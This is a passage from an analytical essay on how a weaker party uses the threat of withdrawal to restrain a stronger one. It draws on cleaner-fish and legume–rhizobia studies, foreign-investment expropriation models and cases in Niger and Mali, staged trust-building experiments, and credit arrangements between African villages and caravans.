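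In a second experiment, reported in *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism* (2005), Bshary and Grutter tested responses to cheating directly. They put prawn and fish flakes on the plates. Cleaners strongly preferred prawn, which stood in for mucus. Whenever a cleaner ate prawn, the experimenters used a lever to make the plate either chase it or flee. After six learning trials, cleaners had shifted significantly towards flakes whether the plate chased or fled, so a client that can only leave can still get better service.

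Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making*, used a similar method to study how cleaners behave as an encounter goes on. They tested twelve bluestreak wrasse and twelve of a related species that roams over large areas. Half the time, a bite of prawn ended the trial, and the plate did not come back for about an hour. Both species ate more flakes between the first and second prawn than before the first. Films from the reef showed the same pattern. In 84 encounters where a client flinched at least twice, the wait for the second flinch was longer than for the first, by about 38% in the bluestreak wrasse and 89% in the roaming species.

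In their model, this happens because a client covered in parasites gains so much from staying that it puts up with a few bites. As the cleaner removes the parasites, the client has less reason to stay, so the cleaner must bite less to keep it. Cooperation therefore rises towards the end of the encounter, whereas in a game with a known last round it collapses. The important difference is probably that the client decides when the encounter ends. The beginning is more worrying for a weak party, because cleaners cheat most when the client's need is greatest.

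The roaming species also cheats more often overall. Its clients can't easily avoid it or find it again. It behaves better in the core of its range, where it is more likely to meet the same fish again soon. However, need does not fully explain cooperation. *The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* (2025) reports that well-fed cleaners were more cooperative, even though they depended less on their clients. In the plate experiments, this held only when the temptation to cheat was low.

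### A model of leaving

Johnstone and Bshary (2002), in *From parasitism to mutualism*, asked how far the power to leave can protect a client that has no other defence. The cleaner chooses how heavily to exploit the client, x, and the client then chooses how long to stay, t. Their payoffs are

client: 1 − e^(−t/k) − xt

cleaner: 1 − e^(−t/k) + cxt

The first part of each line is the benefit of cleaning, which both sides share. It grows quickly at first and then levels off at 1 as the parasites run out. With a larger k, it takes longer to level off. The number c measures temptation, or how much the cleaner gains for each unit of harm it does.

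The client stays until the harm from bites in the next moment would equal the benefit from cleaning, so heavier biting makes it leave sooner. The cleaner does best by setting x at e^(−(1 + 1/c))/k, which gives the following results.

| Temptation (c) | How long the client stays | Client's payoff | Cleaner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3k | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 2k | 0.59 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 1.5k | 0.44 | 1.45 |

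If the cleaner were honest, both sides' payoffs would approach 1. The client's threat to leave doesn't achieve that, since the cleaner always bites a little, but it leaves the client better off than if the two had never met. This happens in a single encounter, even if they will never meet again.

The result depends on the client being able to get away, and a cleaner may pursue its client or block its escape. Johnstone and Bshary represent the cleaner's control over when the encounter ends with a number, s, which runs from 0 when the client has full control to 1 when the cleaner does. For a single encounter with c at 1, the client starts to lose overall once s passes about 0.28. At 0.5 it can no longer escape, and nothing in the model limits what the cleaner takes. A right to leave may therefore be worth very little if the strong party can obstruct it, even if the weak party sometimes gets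 away.

Unlike the 2002 model, the 2008 version includes what happens after each encounter. Cleaners and clients search for new partners, and the search takes longer for whichever side is more common. If clients are plentiful, a cleaner soon finds another, so it loses little by biting hard. Clients also tolerate more biting, because each would have to search longer for another cleaner. Exploitation falls as clients become scarcer, and stops altogether if the temptation to exploit is low enough.

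In the model, when cleaners are scarce, they may also bite clients even if they gain nothing directly from it (c = 0). The bites drive away a client whose parasites have nearly run out, which frees the cleaner to find one with more parasites. A strong party with plenty of replacements may therefore want the weak party to leave, in which case the weak party's threat to leave would be useless.

### Plants that stop feeding their partners

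Peas, soybeans and other legumes trade with soil bacteria called rhizobia. The plant grows small swellings on its roots, called nodules, and supplies the bacteria inside them with carbon compounds. In return, the bacteria fix nitrogen, which means they turn nitrogen gas into a form the plant can use. This takes a lot of energy that the bacteria might otherwise use to reproduce. Westhoek, Field and colleagues (2017) explain in *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* that one plant usually hosts several strains, so a strain that fixes no nitrogen can live off the others' efforts. Despite its size, the plant is in the weak party's position in the trust game, because it builds the nodule before it can tell whether the bacteria will fix nitrogen.

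In *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism* (2003), Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues made cooperative bacteria behave like cheats by replacing the air around soybean roots with argon and oxygen, which left the bacteria no nitrogen to fix. They did this to whole plants, to half of a plant's roots and to single nodules. The bacteria's reproductive success fell by about half. The plants seemed to be reducing the oxygen supply to the nodules that fixed no nitrogen.

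In their review *Host-imposed Control Mechanisms in the Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis*, Porter, Dupin and colleagues, who include two members of the soybean team, caution that bacteria in argon still use energy to make hydrogen, energy that a real cheat might save. They add that it is unclear whether the lack of oxygen caused the fall in reproduction.

More recent work on peas shows that the plant's response to a strain depends on which other strains are available. Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, used three closely related strains. The middle strain fixed 67% as much nitrogen as the best, and the worst fixed 43% as much. They measured nodule size after 28 days because it is a good guide to how much carbon the plant supplies. The middle strain's nodules were smaller when it shared a plant with the best strain, but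 not when it shared one with the worst. In a separate test, the worst strain's nodules were smaller than the best strain's even when one plant's roots were split between two pots with one strain in each, so the plant's comparison covers its whole root system.

Underwood and Poole also varied the worst strain's share of the bacteria they added, from a tenth to nine-tenths. The more nodules it filled, the larger those nodules grew, until they were nearly as big as the best strain's. A plant that depends on poor suppliers for most of its nitrogen can't cut them all off without running short of nitrogen. So a strong party that dominates the market may go unpunished for poor service even if the weak party can see that it is poor.

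Some legumes also screen bacteria before admitting them, but Porter and colleagues note that this screening is easy to exploit. Bacteria can evolve to help the plant less while giving off the same chemical signals. Legumes therefore also need to respond to how much the bacteria help once inside.

Yucca plants face a similar problem with the moths that pollinate them. The female moth carries pollen to the flowers and lays her eggs there, and the larvae eat some of the seeds. Olle Pellmyr and Chad Huth found in 1994 that yuccas were more likely to drop flowers that held many eggs or little pollen. The larvae in a dropped flower die. Johnstone and Bshary suggest that a plant with many fruits might tolerate fewer larvae in each, because it can easily put its resources into another fruit. Wasps pollinate figs, and *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms*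 cites a finding that fig trees with stronger sanctions tend to have fewer wasps that don't pollinate.

Plants have trouble withdrawing from a cheat that shares a flower or nodule with a good partner. A cooperative moth loses her young if another moth has laid too many eggs in the same flower. Porter and colleagues report that often about a fifth of nodules contain more than one strain, though some legumes can apparently single out useless bacteria even in these mixed nodules.

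### Did plants evolve to punish?

Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues, in *Are Mutualisms Maintained by Host Sanctions or Partner Fidelity Feedback?* (2010), argued against the idea, implied by the word "sanction", that plants evolved their responses to punish cheats. They used the economic theory of employment contracts to separate two explanations. Under host sanctions, a plant detects cheating and bears a cost to punish it. Under partner fidelity feedback, a plant invests in the parts that bring a return and stops investing in the rest, as it would with a damaged shoot. In their model, costly punishment was unlikely to evolve from scratch, and they judged that feedback better fitted the published data on legumes and yuccas. In Harvard Gazette's *I'll get mine, Jack* (2010), a member of the team compared a cheating partner to an environmental setback "such as infertile soil".

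A plant's threat to withdraw is credible if withdrawing saves it resources, because it then needs no further reason to do it. In *Sanctions and mutualism stability* (2002), West, Kiers and colleagues built a model in which plants benefit from imposing sanctions.

Kiers and three colleagues answered in 2011 that the plants' response distributes resources efficiently and affects the bacteria as a side effect. In *Reply to Kiers et al* (2011), Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues agreed and said this was what they meant by partner fidelity feedback, so part of the dispute was about names.

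Weyl and colleagues also proposed a test. If plants merely invest where they get a return, they should shut down nodules when the soil offers enough nitrogen, even if the bacteria inside are cooperating. Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, studied a relative of alfalfa. They gave some plants mutant bacteria that couldn't fix nitrogen, kept others in argon, and gave others a lot of nitrogen fertiliser. In all three cases the nodules lost much of their colour, a sign that they contained less of the protein that carries oxygen to the bacteria. The response to fertiliser fits the feedback view. It also means that a partner can lose support despite cooperating if its services are no longer needed.

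However, Chen and colleagues found that sanctioned nodules also switched on markers of the plant's defences against microbes. This suggests that the plant may attack the bacteria as well as starve them, which fits the idea of punishment better. This evidence is not conclusive, because a plant might react the same way to any failing tissue.

Megan Frederickson, one of Weyl's co-authors, argued in *Rethinking Mutualism Stability* (2013) that there was little evidence that cheating had caused sanctions to evolve. Plants may have dropped damaged flowers long before any moth pollinated them. Jones, Afkhami and colleagues argue in *Cheaters must prosper* that biologists often define cheating in ways that miss the evolutionary threat. A strain that fixes little nitrogen endangers the partnership only if it does better by fixing less, and some poor partners may gain nothing from it.

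Modelling has since given some support to the feedback view. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* (2025) found that feedback alone could keep plants and root fungi cooperating under some conditions. Underwood and Poole reject the simplest form of the feedback view, in which the nodules that use the most energy automatically draw the most carbon, because bacteria could then get more carbon by using energy for their own growth. But they think peas feed as many nodules as they need to get enough nitrogen, which is close to what Weyl and colleagues proposed. The origin of these responses remains uncertain, but it matters less to a weak party than the fact that withdrawal can discipline a partner even if nobody intends it as a punishment.

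### How long a replacement takes

The common rule in these cases is that leaving disciplines the strong partner only if the leaver is costly to replace. In the trust game, suppose that the strong party cheats each partner once, the partner leaves for good, and a replacement arrives after n rounds without trade. If the newcomers know nothing about the past, the strong party can cheat them as well. Honesty is then at least as profitable only if

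2(1 + δ + δ² + ... + δⁿ) ≥ 6

The left side is what the strong party would have earned by staying honest until the replacement could start trading. If the wait is two rounds or less, the condition fails for every δ below 1, so even a very patient strong party will cheat. The strong party stays honest if the wait is at least three rounds when δ is 0.9, or at least four when δ is 0.75. The condition is stricter than in the earlier case, where a second supplier gave the strong party 1.5 a round, because here the strong party goes on to cheat the replacement too.

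Reputation can lengthen a cleaner fish's wait for another client. Johnstone and Bshary note that client fish may avoid a cleaner they have seen cheating another client, so a cleaner that bites one client can lose others too.

Having other partners available makes the weak party's threat to leave more believable, but it doesn't make leaving hurt the strong party. A visitor fish with ten cleaners to choose from can protect itself from a bad one, but the bad cleaner has no reason to improve if other clients are waiting. Anyone judging a bargain should therefore estimate how long each side would wait for another partner, and be most worried when the strong party's wait is short and the weak party's is long.

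### Selection without foresight

Natural selection shaped most of these behaviours, and it works without foresight. A yucca drops flowers without planning, and moth larvae can't negotiate with it. The yucca's response is therefore more dependable than a human boycott, which the strong party may be able to talk people out of. However, a strong party that plans ahead could stay honest while it lines up replacements and cheat once they are ready, whereas a cleaner fish can't raise its own supply of clients.

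The fish do learn, however. In *Juvenile cleaner fish can socially learn the consequences of cheating*, Truskanov, Emery and Bshary (2020) let young cleaners watch adults feed from model clients. Those that saw clients flee after being cheated behaved more cooperatively. But young cleaners also learned to prefer clients that tolerated cheating, so a client that never leaves may attract cleaners that exploit it.

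The evidence is also biased towards success, because biologists can study only the partnerships that have survived. Several plant lineages have lost the ability to form nodules, and Underwood and Poole suggest that bacteria that escaped sanctions may be one reason. Anyone judging from surviving mutualisms will therefore probably overestimate how often the power to leave is enough to sustain cooperation.

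## Tracking how the bargain changes once assets are committed: foreign investment

Unlike a client fish leaving a cleaner, a company that leaves a foreign country cannot take its mine with it. Before it builds, the company can choose among countries, and governments compete for it with tax holidays and subsidies. Once the mine is built, the host government can keep it, and the company can withhold only the money and skill it has not yet brought in. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. The company loses bargaining power because it has already spent its money, even if neither side's military power has changed.

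The host country is the strong party because nobody can make it keep its contract. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, quote a 1974 United Nations resolution under which every state may nationalise foreign property and settle compensation disputes in its own courts. An agreement therefore lasts only if the host gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. Their model of such agreements, published in its final form in 1994, has become a standard way to study the problem.

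### What the host can run by itself

Suppose a company spends 250 on a mine that then yields 100 a round after running costs, and the host promises to take only 40 of that. At a δ of 0.8, the company's 60 a round is worth 300, so it builds. Once the mine is built, a host that can run it just as well can get all 100 a round by seizing it. A patient host is still tempted, because it gains an extra 60 in every round. The company could deter it only by withholding other projects worth at least 60 a round to the host.

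In 1984 Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz modelled a company that can also withdraw something the host can't seize, such as its managers' skill. If the host's own managers could get only 30 a round out of the mine, the host would do better to leave the company alone and collect 40. Christensen (2010), in *Democracy and Expropriations*, explains that the company invests only as long as the host would lose more in productivity than it gained by seizing the assets. The host therefore never seizes anything, but the company invests less than it would if it could enforce its contract. A host with good managers of its own attracts less foreign investment, because it would lose less by seizing.

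Eaton and Gersovitz assume that the host decides whether to seize before the company commits its managers for the round, an assumption Thomas and Worrall consider forced. If the host can instead seize after the managers have produced the round's output, it gets 100 at once and 30 a round afterwards, so it stays honest only if δ is at least 0.86. The company's protection also weakens as local engineers learn the work. Once they can get more than 40 a round out of the mine, the host does better without the company at any δ.

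### Why investment starts small and grows

Thomas and Worrall study a project that needs new investment in every round. The company moves first and chooses how much to invest, I. Chance, such as a change in prices, then determines the value of the output, r. Finally, the host either accepts an agreed payment, t, or keeps all the output. The investment wears out within the round, and the host can't run the project alone. If the host seizes the output, the company never invests again. The host stays honest if

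t + δV ≥ r

where V is the value, at the start of the next round, of everything the host would go on to receive by keeping the agreement.

Suppose that an investment of I always produces output of 20√I. With no risk of seizure, the company would invest 100 a round, because each extra unit beyond that would add less than one unit of output. Output would be 200, leaving a profit of 100 to share.

Now let δ be 0.8, and suppose the terms must be the same in every round. The company does best by investing 64 and paying the host 32. Output is 160, so the company keeps 64 after subtracting the investment and the payment. It can't safely invest more without raising the payment, because 32 a round has a present value of 160, exactly as much as the host could seize.

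The company can improve on this by paying the host nothing in the first round and 40 in every later one. At the start, that is still worth 160 to the host. But from the second round on, the host expects payments worth 200, so the company can safely invest the full 100. This raises the company's total from 320 to 336.

If the company can dictate the terms, it delays the payments even longer. The last two columns show the value, at the start of each round, of each side's income from that round onward.

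| Round | Company invests | Output | Host receives | Company keeps | Host's future income | Company's future income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 105 | 0 | 77 | 105 | 361 |
| 2 | 43 | 131 | 0 | 88 | 131 | 354 |
| 3 | 67 | 164 | 0 | 97 | 164 | 333 |
| 4 and after | 100 | 200 | 41 | 59 | 205 | 295 |

Investment starts low because the host's payments are still far off, so even a modest output would tempt it to seize what the company produces. As the payments get closer, their value to the host grows by a quarter each round, and the company can put more output at risk. The company's future income declines over the same period because it will soon have to start paying the host. Thomas and Worrall read this as a version of Vernon's obsolescing bargain, though here both sides expect the change from the start, and it doesn't depend on a large initial outlay.

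The host must still be reasonably patient. In this example, investment eventually reaches 100 only if δ is at least 0.5. If δ is 0.4, investment never exceeds 64, and the company eventually hands over all its profit. Unpredictable output makes the problem worse. In Thomas and Worrall's example, where output is zero half the time and twice the average otherwise, full investment requires a δ of two-thirds. A good round doubles what the host can seize but does not improve later rounds unless the company promises more.

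Thomas and Worrall also consider a company that is unwilling to stay away forever after a seizure. If the two sides start again on the terms the company likes best, with the host's payments delayed once more, full investment is still possible in the example with steady output, but δ must be at least 0.71 rather than 0.5. The company can therefore forgive the host without encouraging another seizure, as long as the host returns to the start of the payment schedule.

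### When governments change

Late rewards work in the model because the host is a single player that will be there to collect them. A real government may have to forgo money now so that its successor can have it later. Christensen argues that a president who expects to lose the next election cares less about the investment that a seizure would drive away. Voters can also restrain presidents by punishing bad decisions at elections, but only where competition for office is strong enough. Data on seven mineral industries in 27 developing countries between 1960 and 2002 largely support this account.

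A new government may also distrust the deal it inherits. *Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation* (Hajzler and Rosborough, 2016) extends Thomas and Worrall's model to officials who take bribes and let a company invest more than the official contract allows. The public can't see the investment directly, and a new government may find that the assets are worth more than the payments it was promised. In this model, seizure is most likely before the host has received any payments. The payment schedule that best protects a company from an honest, long-lived host therefore leaves it exposed to seizure if the host's citizens come to think that somebody sold their minerals too cheaply.

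The study's data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Weak legal protection for investors was associated with more seizures only in countries with above-average corruption. Hajzler and Rosborough acknowledge that corrupt officials who use seizure to extort bribes could produce the same pattern.

### Counting seizures

Between 1960 and 1976, governments in 76 developing countries forced foreign owners to give up at least 1,535 firms. Thomas and Worrall take this figure from the political scientist Stephen Kobrin, whose count includes forced sales and forced changes of contract that transferred ownership. By book value, the firms made up 4.4% of all foreign-owned business in those countries. The takeovers peaked in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and Thomas and Worrall, writing in 1990, reported no major seizures after 1978.

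Investors weren't necessarily safer once governments stopped seizing firms. Kobrin thought the seizures had stopped partly because governments had learned to control firms through regulation. A host government can also raise taxes after a firm has invested, and rich countries do this too. Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982. A count of seizures leaves out these ways of changing the bargain.

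Seizures later returned. In a Bank of Canada working paper, Hajzler and Rosborough counted 162 acts of expropriation in 44 countries between 1990 and 2014. An act covers everything that one country takes in one industry in one year, so the figure can't be compared directly with Kobrin's count of 1,535 firms. On a comparable measure, seizures remained much rarer than at the earlier peak. They rose until 2010 and then declined, and Venezuela alone accounted for almost a quarter of them.

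Seizures also tended to rise and fall with mineral and energy prices. The patience condition predicts this, since a high price increases what the host can take today without necessarily increasing what it can expect to earn under the contract.

### Why mines are riskier than factories

Natural resources accounted for 44% of expropriation acts between 1990 and 2014. In data going back to 1960, Hajzler's *Resource-based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies* finds that mining, petroleum and other primary industries typically accounted for about 40% of the acts but only about 22% of developing countries' output.

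Christensen calls these industries "ideal" for expropriation. The company pays most of the cost before the first sale, and it can't move the ore. Once a mine is running, most developing countries can find the technology to keep it going. The product needs no brand, so the new owner should be able to sell it for about the same price as the old one did.

A car factory loses value much faster without its foreign owner, because it needs new models and parts. Thomas and Worrall describe how companies deliberately increase this dependence. Some divide production among several countries, choose technology that is hard to operate without help, or keep innovating. Others make important investments in stages, so that they have something new to offer when the host makes demands. Research on Mexico's car industry even suggests that power can shift towards the foreign company, as local firms come to depend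 on it and lobby for it.

Know-how is probably only part of the explanation. Mineral prices swing widely, creating sudden temptations, and governments negotiate mining contracts directly, which gives officials opportunities to take bribes. The counts can't separate these causes.

They do show that investors return to countries that have seized assets before. Bolivia took over foreign oil or mining interests in 1937, 1969 and 2006. Venezuela nationalised petroleum in the mid-1970s, invited foreign companies back in the 1990s and then seized assets again. Exxon lost assets both times. Resources made up 35% of foreign investment in countries that had recently expropriated, compared with 16% in the others, although the two groups depended on resources to a similar degree.

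Hajzler's explanation is that risky countries sell their mineral rights cheaply. Venezuela cut royalties on many contracts to 1% of revenue during its reopening. A host with a bad record may therefore get worse terms rather than lose investment for good. This is a much weaker penalty than the permanent withdrawal of investment in Thomas and Worrall's basic model.

### Niger's uranium

In Niger, the French company Orano owned 63.4% of SOMAÏR, which mined uranium at Arlit, and the state owned the rest. World Nuclear News' *Niger awards Arlit uranium mining permit to state-owned company* (2026) describes how the bargain ended. Niger revoked Orano's mining permits after a military coup in July 2023. Orano said in December 2024 that it had lost control of its mines there, and Niger nationalised SOMAÏR in June 2025. In August 2026 the government gave the Arlit permit to a new state company.

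Niger found it easier to keep the mine than to sell its output. Orano had begun arbitration at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a tribunal system linked to the World Bank. Orano's *The ICSID Arbitral Tribunal Opposes the Sale by the State of Niger* reports that in September 2025 the tribunal ordered Niger not to sell or transfer the uranium it had withheld from the company. Hessoun's *Uranium du Niger* (2026) reports that by the end of May 2026 Niger had exported none since the nationalisation. More than 1,800 tonnes, worth about $380 million, were still in the country.

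According to *Uranium du Niger* (Noude, 2026), a shipment was still stuck at Niamey airport in August because of the dispute, though a Romanian firm had reportedly offered to buy a third of the stock. In late September, Niger's prime minister announced that the country would now sell its uranium itself.

Orano has meanwhile taken its search for uranium elsewhere and now holds 18 exploration permits in Botswana, according to Traoré's *Uranium* (2026). But other investors have not boycotted Niger. In 2024 the government took the rights to another uranium project, Madaouela, from GoviEx. In 2026 it agreed terms for the project with Atomic Eagle, an Australia-based company, and kept 40% for the state. World Nuclear News' *Agreement clears way for resumption of Niger uranium project* (2026) adds that the deal starts the process of ending arbitration over Madaouela.

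### Mali's gold

Mali's dispute with the Canadian company Barrick ended with new terms rather than permanent seizure. Barrick owns 80% of the Loulo-Gounkoto complex, the country's largest gold producer, and the state owns 20%. From 2023 the military-led government demanded higher taxes and a larger state share in mining projects under a new mining code, and Barrick resisted. MiningMX's *Barrick executive visits Mali in sign of improved relations* (2026) reports that Mali imprisoned four local executives for a year and issued an arrest warrant for the company's chief executive.

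The complex stopped operating in January 2025. In June a Malian judge placed it under provisional administration, according to The Canadian Press' *Barrick Mining reaches deal to settle dispute with government in Mali* (2025). A Crest Africa timeline shows that four months after taking over, the administrators were only then preparing to start underground mining at Loulo. Running a large mine without its operator may be harder than Christensen's description suggests.

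The two sides settled in November 2025. Barrick recovered control, and Mali agreed to free the executives and drop the charges. Mining Weekly's *Barrick, Mali government agree to resolve gold mine dispute* adds that Mali extended the mining permit by ten years, while Barrick accepted the new code and dropped its arbitration case. Barrick also agreed to pay Mali about $430 million, according to Afronomicslaw's *Barrick Mining Corporation v. Republic of Mali*.

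The settlement still held a year later. In November 2026 the head of Barrick's international business met Mali's prime minister and repeated the promise to follow the code. Production has only partly recovered. Ecofin Agency's *Barrick’s Mali Gold Complex Rebounds After Shutdown* (2026) puts it at about 190,000 ounces in the first half of 2026, roughly half the 2024 rate.

### Withholding without courts or allies

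Orano and Barrick could do more than withhold their money and skill, so their experience overstates the leverage of a party that can only withhold. In Niger, the tribunal's order probably hurt the government more than Orano's departure did. Without arbitration, Niger would have had a much clearer claim to own the uranium when offering it to buyers. Orano could then only have threatened to invest its money and skill elsewhere, and Atomic Eagle's arrival suggests that Niger can replace at least some of what it would lose.

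Withholding seems to have mattered more in Mali, where the shutdown deprived the government of income from its largest gold mine. Mali had no comparable shortage of other investors. *B2Gold wins Mali permit after guidance cut* (Lazenby, 2026) reports that in August 2026 another foreign company won a permit to expand its gold mining there. Barrick got its mine back but lost the argument about terms. It gave up its arbitration case as part of the deal, so the case was at least a bargaining chip, which a company without access to a tribunal would have lacked. Only weeks earlier, however, the tribunal had refused to speed the case up.

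Foreign governments can also apply pressure, but this sometimes backfires. The Hickenlooper Amendment, a US law of the early 1960s, required the government to suspend aid to any country that seized American property and did not meet its legal obligations within six months. The government used it only once, against Sri Lanka in 1963, after Sri Lanka nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of several American companies. Since it had already lost the aid, Sri Lanka responded by taking over nearly all the rest. A weak party that withdraws all cooperation after the first betrayal could likewise lose the assets that are still within the stronger party's reach.

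There is also little evidence that fear of trade retaliation prevents many seizures. When Argentina took over assets of the Spanish oil company Repsol in 2012, Spain said it would restrict fuel imports from Argentina. If such threats worked reliably, countries that depend heavily on exports should seize less. Hajzler and Rosborough found no such relationship after controlling for corruption, income and other differences. However, a country's total exports are a crude measure of how much retaliation by one government could hurt it.

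The older figures offer the best hint of how well the threat of withholding future investment works by itself. Thomas and Worrall judged that companies could not generally count on support from their home governments or from one another, yet host countries that expropriated between 1960 and 1976 took less than 5% of foreign-owned firms by value. The prospect of losing future investment may have restrained the hosts. But companies had also chosen where to invest and how much to risk, so the figure excludes projects they considered too risky to build.

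## Choosing terms that leave less to take

A company that fears seizure can invest less, but then both sides lose some of the gains from trade. A weak party with some say over the terms may be able to trade just as much while leaving less for the strong party to take at any one time.

### Splitting a delivery

In the trust game, the strong party gains 4 by cheating on a whole round's delivery. The weak party can instead send the goods in ten equal parts, spread evenly over the same period, sending each one only after the strong party has paid for the one before. The strong party then gets 0.2 from each part it pays for and 0.6 from a part it takes without paying, so cheating once gains it only 0.4.

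If δ is 0.5 for the full period, the strong party would cheat on a whole delivery. When the weak party splits the delivery, honest trade is worth about 3 instead of 4 because most of the parts now come later, but cheating brings in only 0.6 instead of 6. The strong party keeps the bargain as long as δ is at least 0.02, compared with 0.67 for a whole delivery.

Splitting the trade into parts works because the weak party can respond to cheating sooner. If it sent one small part per full period, the gain from cheating and the value of future trade would both shrink to a tenth, so the threshold would still be 0.67. But the weak party earns only 0.1 on each part, so an extra 0.1 per part in transport and inspection would use up its whole profit. And if both parties know the tenth part is their last trade, the deal unravels from the end, as in any game with a known last round.

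Splitting a delivery doesn't help if the strong party can reach the parts the weak party has not yet sent. If those parts are in a warehouse it can break into, it can still take everything at once and get 6, more than the 3 from honest trade. The same problem arises if the weak party lets unpaid deliveries pile up, since the strong party can behave well until the stock is worth taking. A company that builds a mine in ten stages is also exposed, because the host can seize all the finished stages together. The company needs another safeguard, such as payments to the host that rise over time.

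### Starting small

Small steps can also help a weak party learn whether its partner is trustworthy. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, modelled partners who jointly decide how much to risk while each is unsure of the other's motives, and he developed the idea further in 2002. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, summarise the main result, which is that trustworthy partners can always reach lasting cooperation by starting small, however rare such partners are. Their own model is closer to the trust game, in that one side sets the stakes each round and the other either honours the deal or ends the relationship by cheating.

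Suppose there is a 10% chance that the strong party is patient, with a δ of 0.9, and a 90% chance that its δ is only 0.5. The impatient kind will cheat sooner or later. The weak party starts with a tenth of the full trade and raises the stakes by a factor g each round. An impatient strong party prefers cheating now to cheating next round if

6 ≥ 2 + 0.5 × 6g

which means that g is at most 4/3. If the stakes rise by less than a third each round, it cheats immediately. If they double, it waits until the fourth round, when it can take eight times as much.

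The table shows the weak party's expected total payoff when its own δ is 0.9. In the last column, the weak party loses 3 instead of 1 from a full-size betrayal.

| How the weak party sets the stakes | Betrayal costs 1 | Betrayal costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full size from the start | 0.1 | −1.7 |
| Start at a tenth and double each round | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Start at a tenth and add 30% each round | 0.5 | 0.3 |

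The best pace depends on how much the weak party loses from a betrayal. When it loses only 1, three honest rounds roughly make up for a betrayal in the fourth, and moving faster lets it reach full trade with a patient partner sooner. When it loses 3, it should go slowly. Hua and Watson find a similar pattern in their model.

The slow schedule is hard to stick to. Only a patient party honours the first step, so by the second round the weak party knows it is safe and wants to jump straight to full trade. But an impatient party that expected the jump would honour the first step too, because waiting one round to cheat at full size is worth 3.2 to it, while cheating immediately is worth only 0.6. Hua and Watson therefore look for schedules that the weak party would never want to speed up or stall. Under these schedules, the stakes rise gradually, and the parties with the most to gain from cheating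 drop out first.

Experiments suggest that small steps help most when cheats are common. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) had 684 students play repeated trust games. In some games the first player could offer low, medium or high trust, and in others only high trust or none. In the riskiest version, three of every eight partners were computers that always cheated. Pairs in that version achieved 13% of the possible joint gains when they could take small steps and 1% when they couldn't. In the basic version, without these computers, giving players the option of small steps reduced the figure from 46% to 33%, since most players were willing to offer high trust anyway.

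In the riskiest version, however, small steps only limited the losses of the players who had to trust, and they still earned slightly less than they would have by never trusting anyone. Good behaviour at low stakes also poorly predicted behaviour at higher stakes. In the first round of the basic version, human partners honoured 59% of low-trust offers but only 29% of medium-trust ones.

A first step can also be too small to reveal anything, because someone who plans to cheat later loses little by cooperating when the first stakes are nearly worthless. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, let players divide the stakes between two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Pairs earned most when they put roughly a third of the stakes in the first round, and players tended towards that split by themselves. The first step should also test whether the other party will cheat. Rauch and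 Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, treat a trial order as a way to learn whether a supplier can carry out a large project, but a capable supplier may still cheat.

### Selling on credit to robbers

Refusing to trade is useless against someone who can rob you instead. In *Trading with Bandits*, Leeson (2007) studied villages in this position in west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, travelled inland from around the Angolan coast to get ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. They controlled the supply of guns and could rob a village and leave before anyone caught them. The villagers couldn't easily move away.

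Leeson's model does not depend on repeated dealing. Suppose, for illustration, that a caravan gets 6 by robbing a village with full stores, 4 by trading, 2 by staying at home and 1 by robbing a village with almost nothing in store. If the villagers build up a stock to sell, the caravan robs them. If they produce only what they need to live on, the caravan stays at home, which leaves them safe but without trade.

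Credit solves this problem. The villagers keep their stores low, and the caravan pays now for ivory that they will gather later, so it can't steal the ivory instead of buying it. The caravan has to wait for its payoff of 4, so it trades if its discount factor δ over the wait is above 0.5. The villagers have a reason to deliver, because a caravan that finds nothing to collect will take whatever they have. (The model leaves out the work they would save by not delivering, so the threatened raid has to be worse for them than doing that work.) A caravan that is owed goods also wants its debtors alive and productive, and wants other caravans to leave them alone.

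Leeson's evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travellers. One of them, Paul Pogge, described traders who paid elephant hunters and rubber gatherers in advance and then waited "months and years" for the goods. The traders often paid in cloth, alcohol or tobacco, which the villagers soon used up, leaving little to take back.

The timing also fits, because credit of this kind protects ivory and rubber but not people, whom a caravan could seize at any time. The travellers rarely mentioned credit in the first half of the century, when the slave trade mattered most, but often did in the second half, after Portugal had banned slave trading in Angola and the trade in ivory, rubber and wax had grown.

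But there are other possible explanations. Pogge thought people would have had little interest in gathering the goods unless someone paid them first, which could be true even if nobody feared robbery. Leeson has no figures comparing raids on villages that owed goods with raids on villages that didn't. The evidence that creditors protected their debtors is also weak. In Leeson's main example, chiefs and traders from Bihe felt cheated in business with a ruler called Msidi and had three caravans plundered to avenge their own losses, not to defend a village.

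A caravan that pays first has to trust the villagers to deliver, but it can use force if they don't. When one chief couldn't repay a trader called Hassani, Hassani took ten men and ten goats to clear the debt. The villagers have to trust the caravan to accept that a debt is settled, and nobody could force it to. Thompson applies this arrangement to a superintelligence. Anyone who copies it should check who decides when the weaker party has delivered enough.

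Villages whose wealth was mostly slaves and livestock couldn't keep so little within raiders' reach. Leeson argues that they made up for this by charging caravans tribute before trading. If four in five caravans came to trade and a raid cost the village 2, a tribute of 0.5 from each honest caravan would cover the losses. Honest caravans would pay only as long as trade on credit was still worth more to them than a raid. Villages often asked for things they could consume quickly, such as an ox, or things raiders didn't want, such as a watch. None of this protected the enslaved people, whom both sides treated as property.

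### Hostages and bonds

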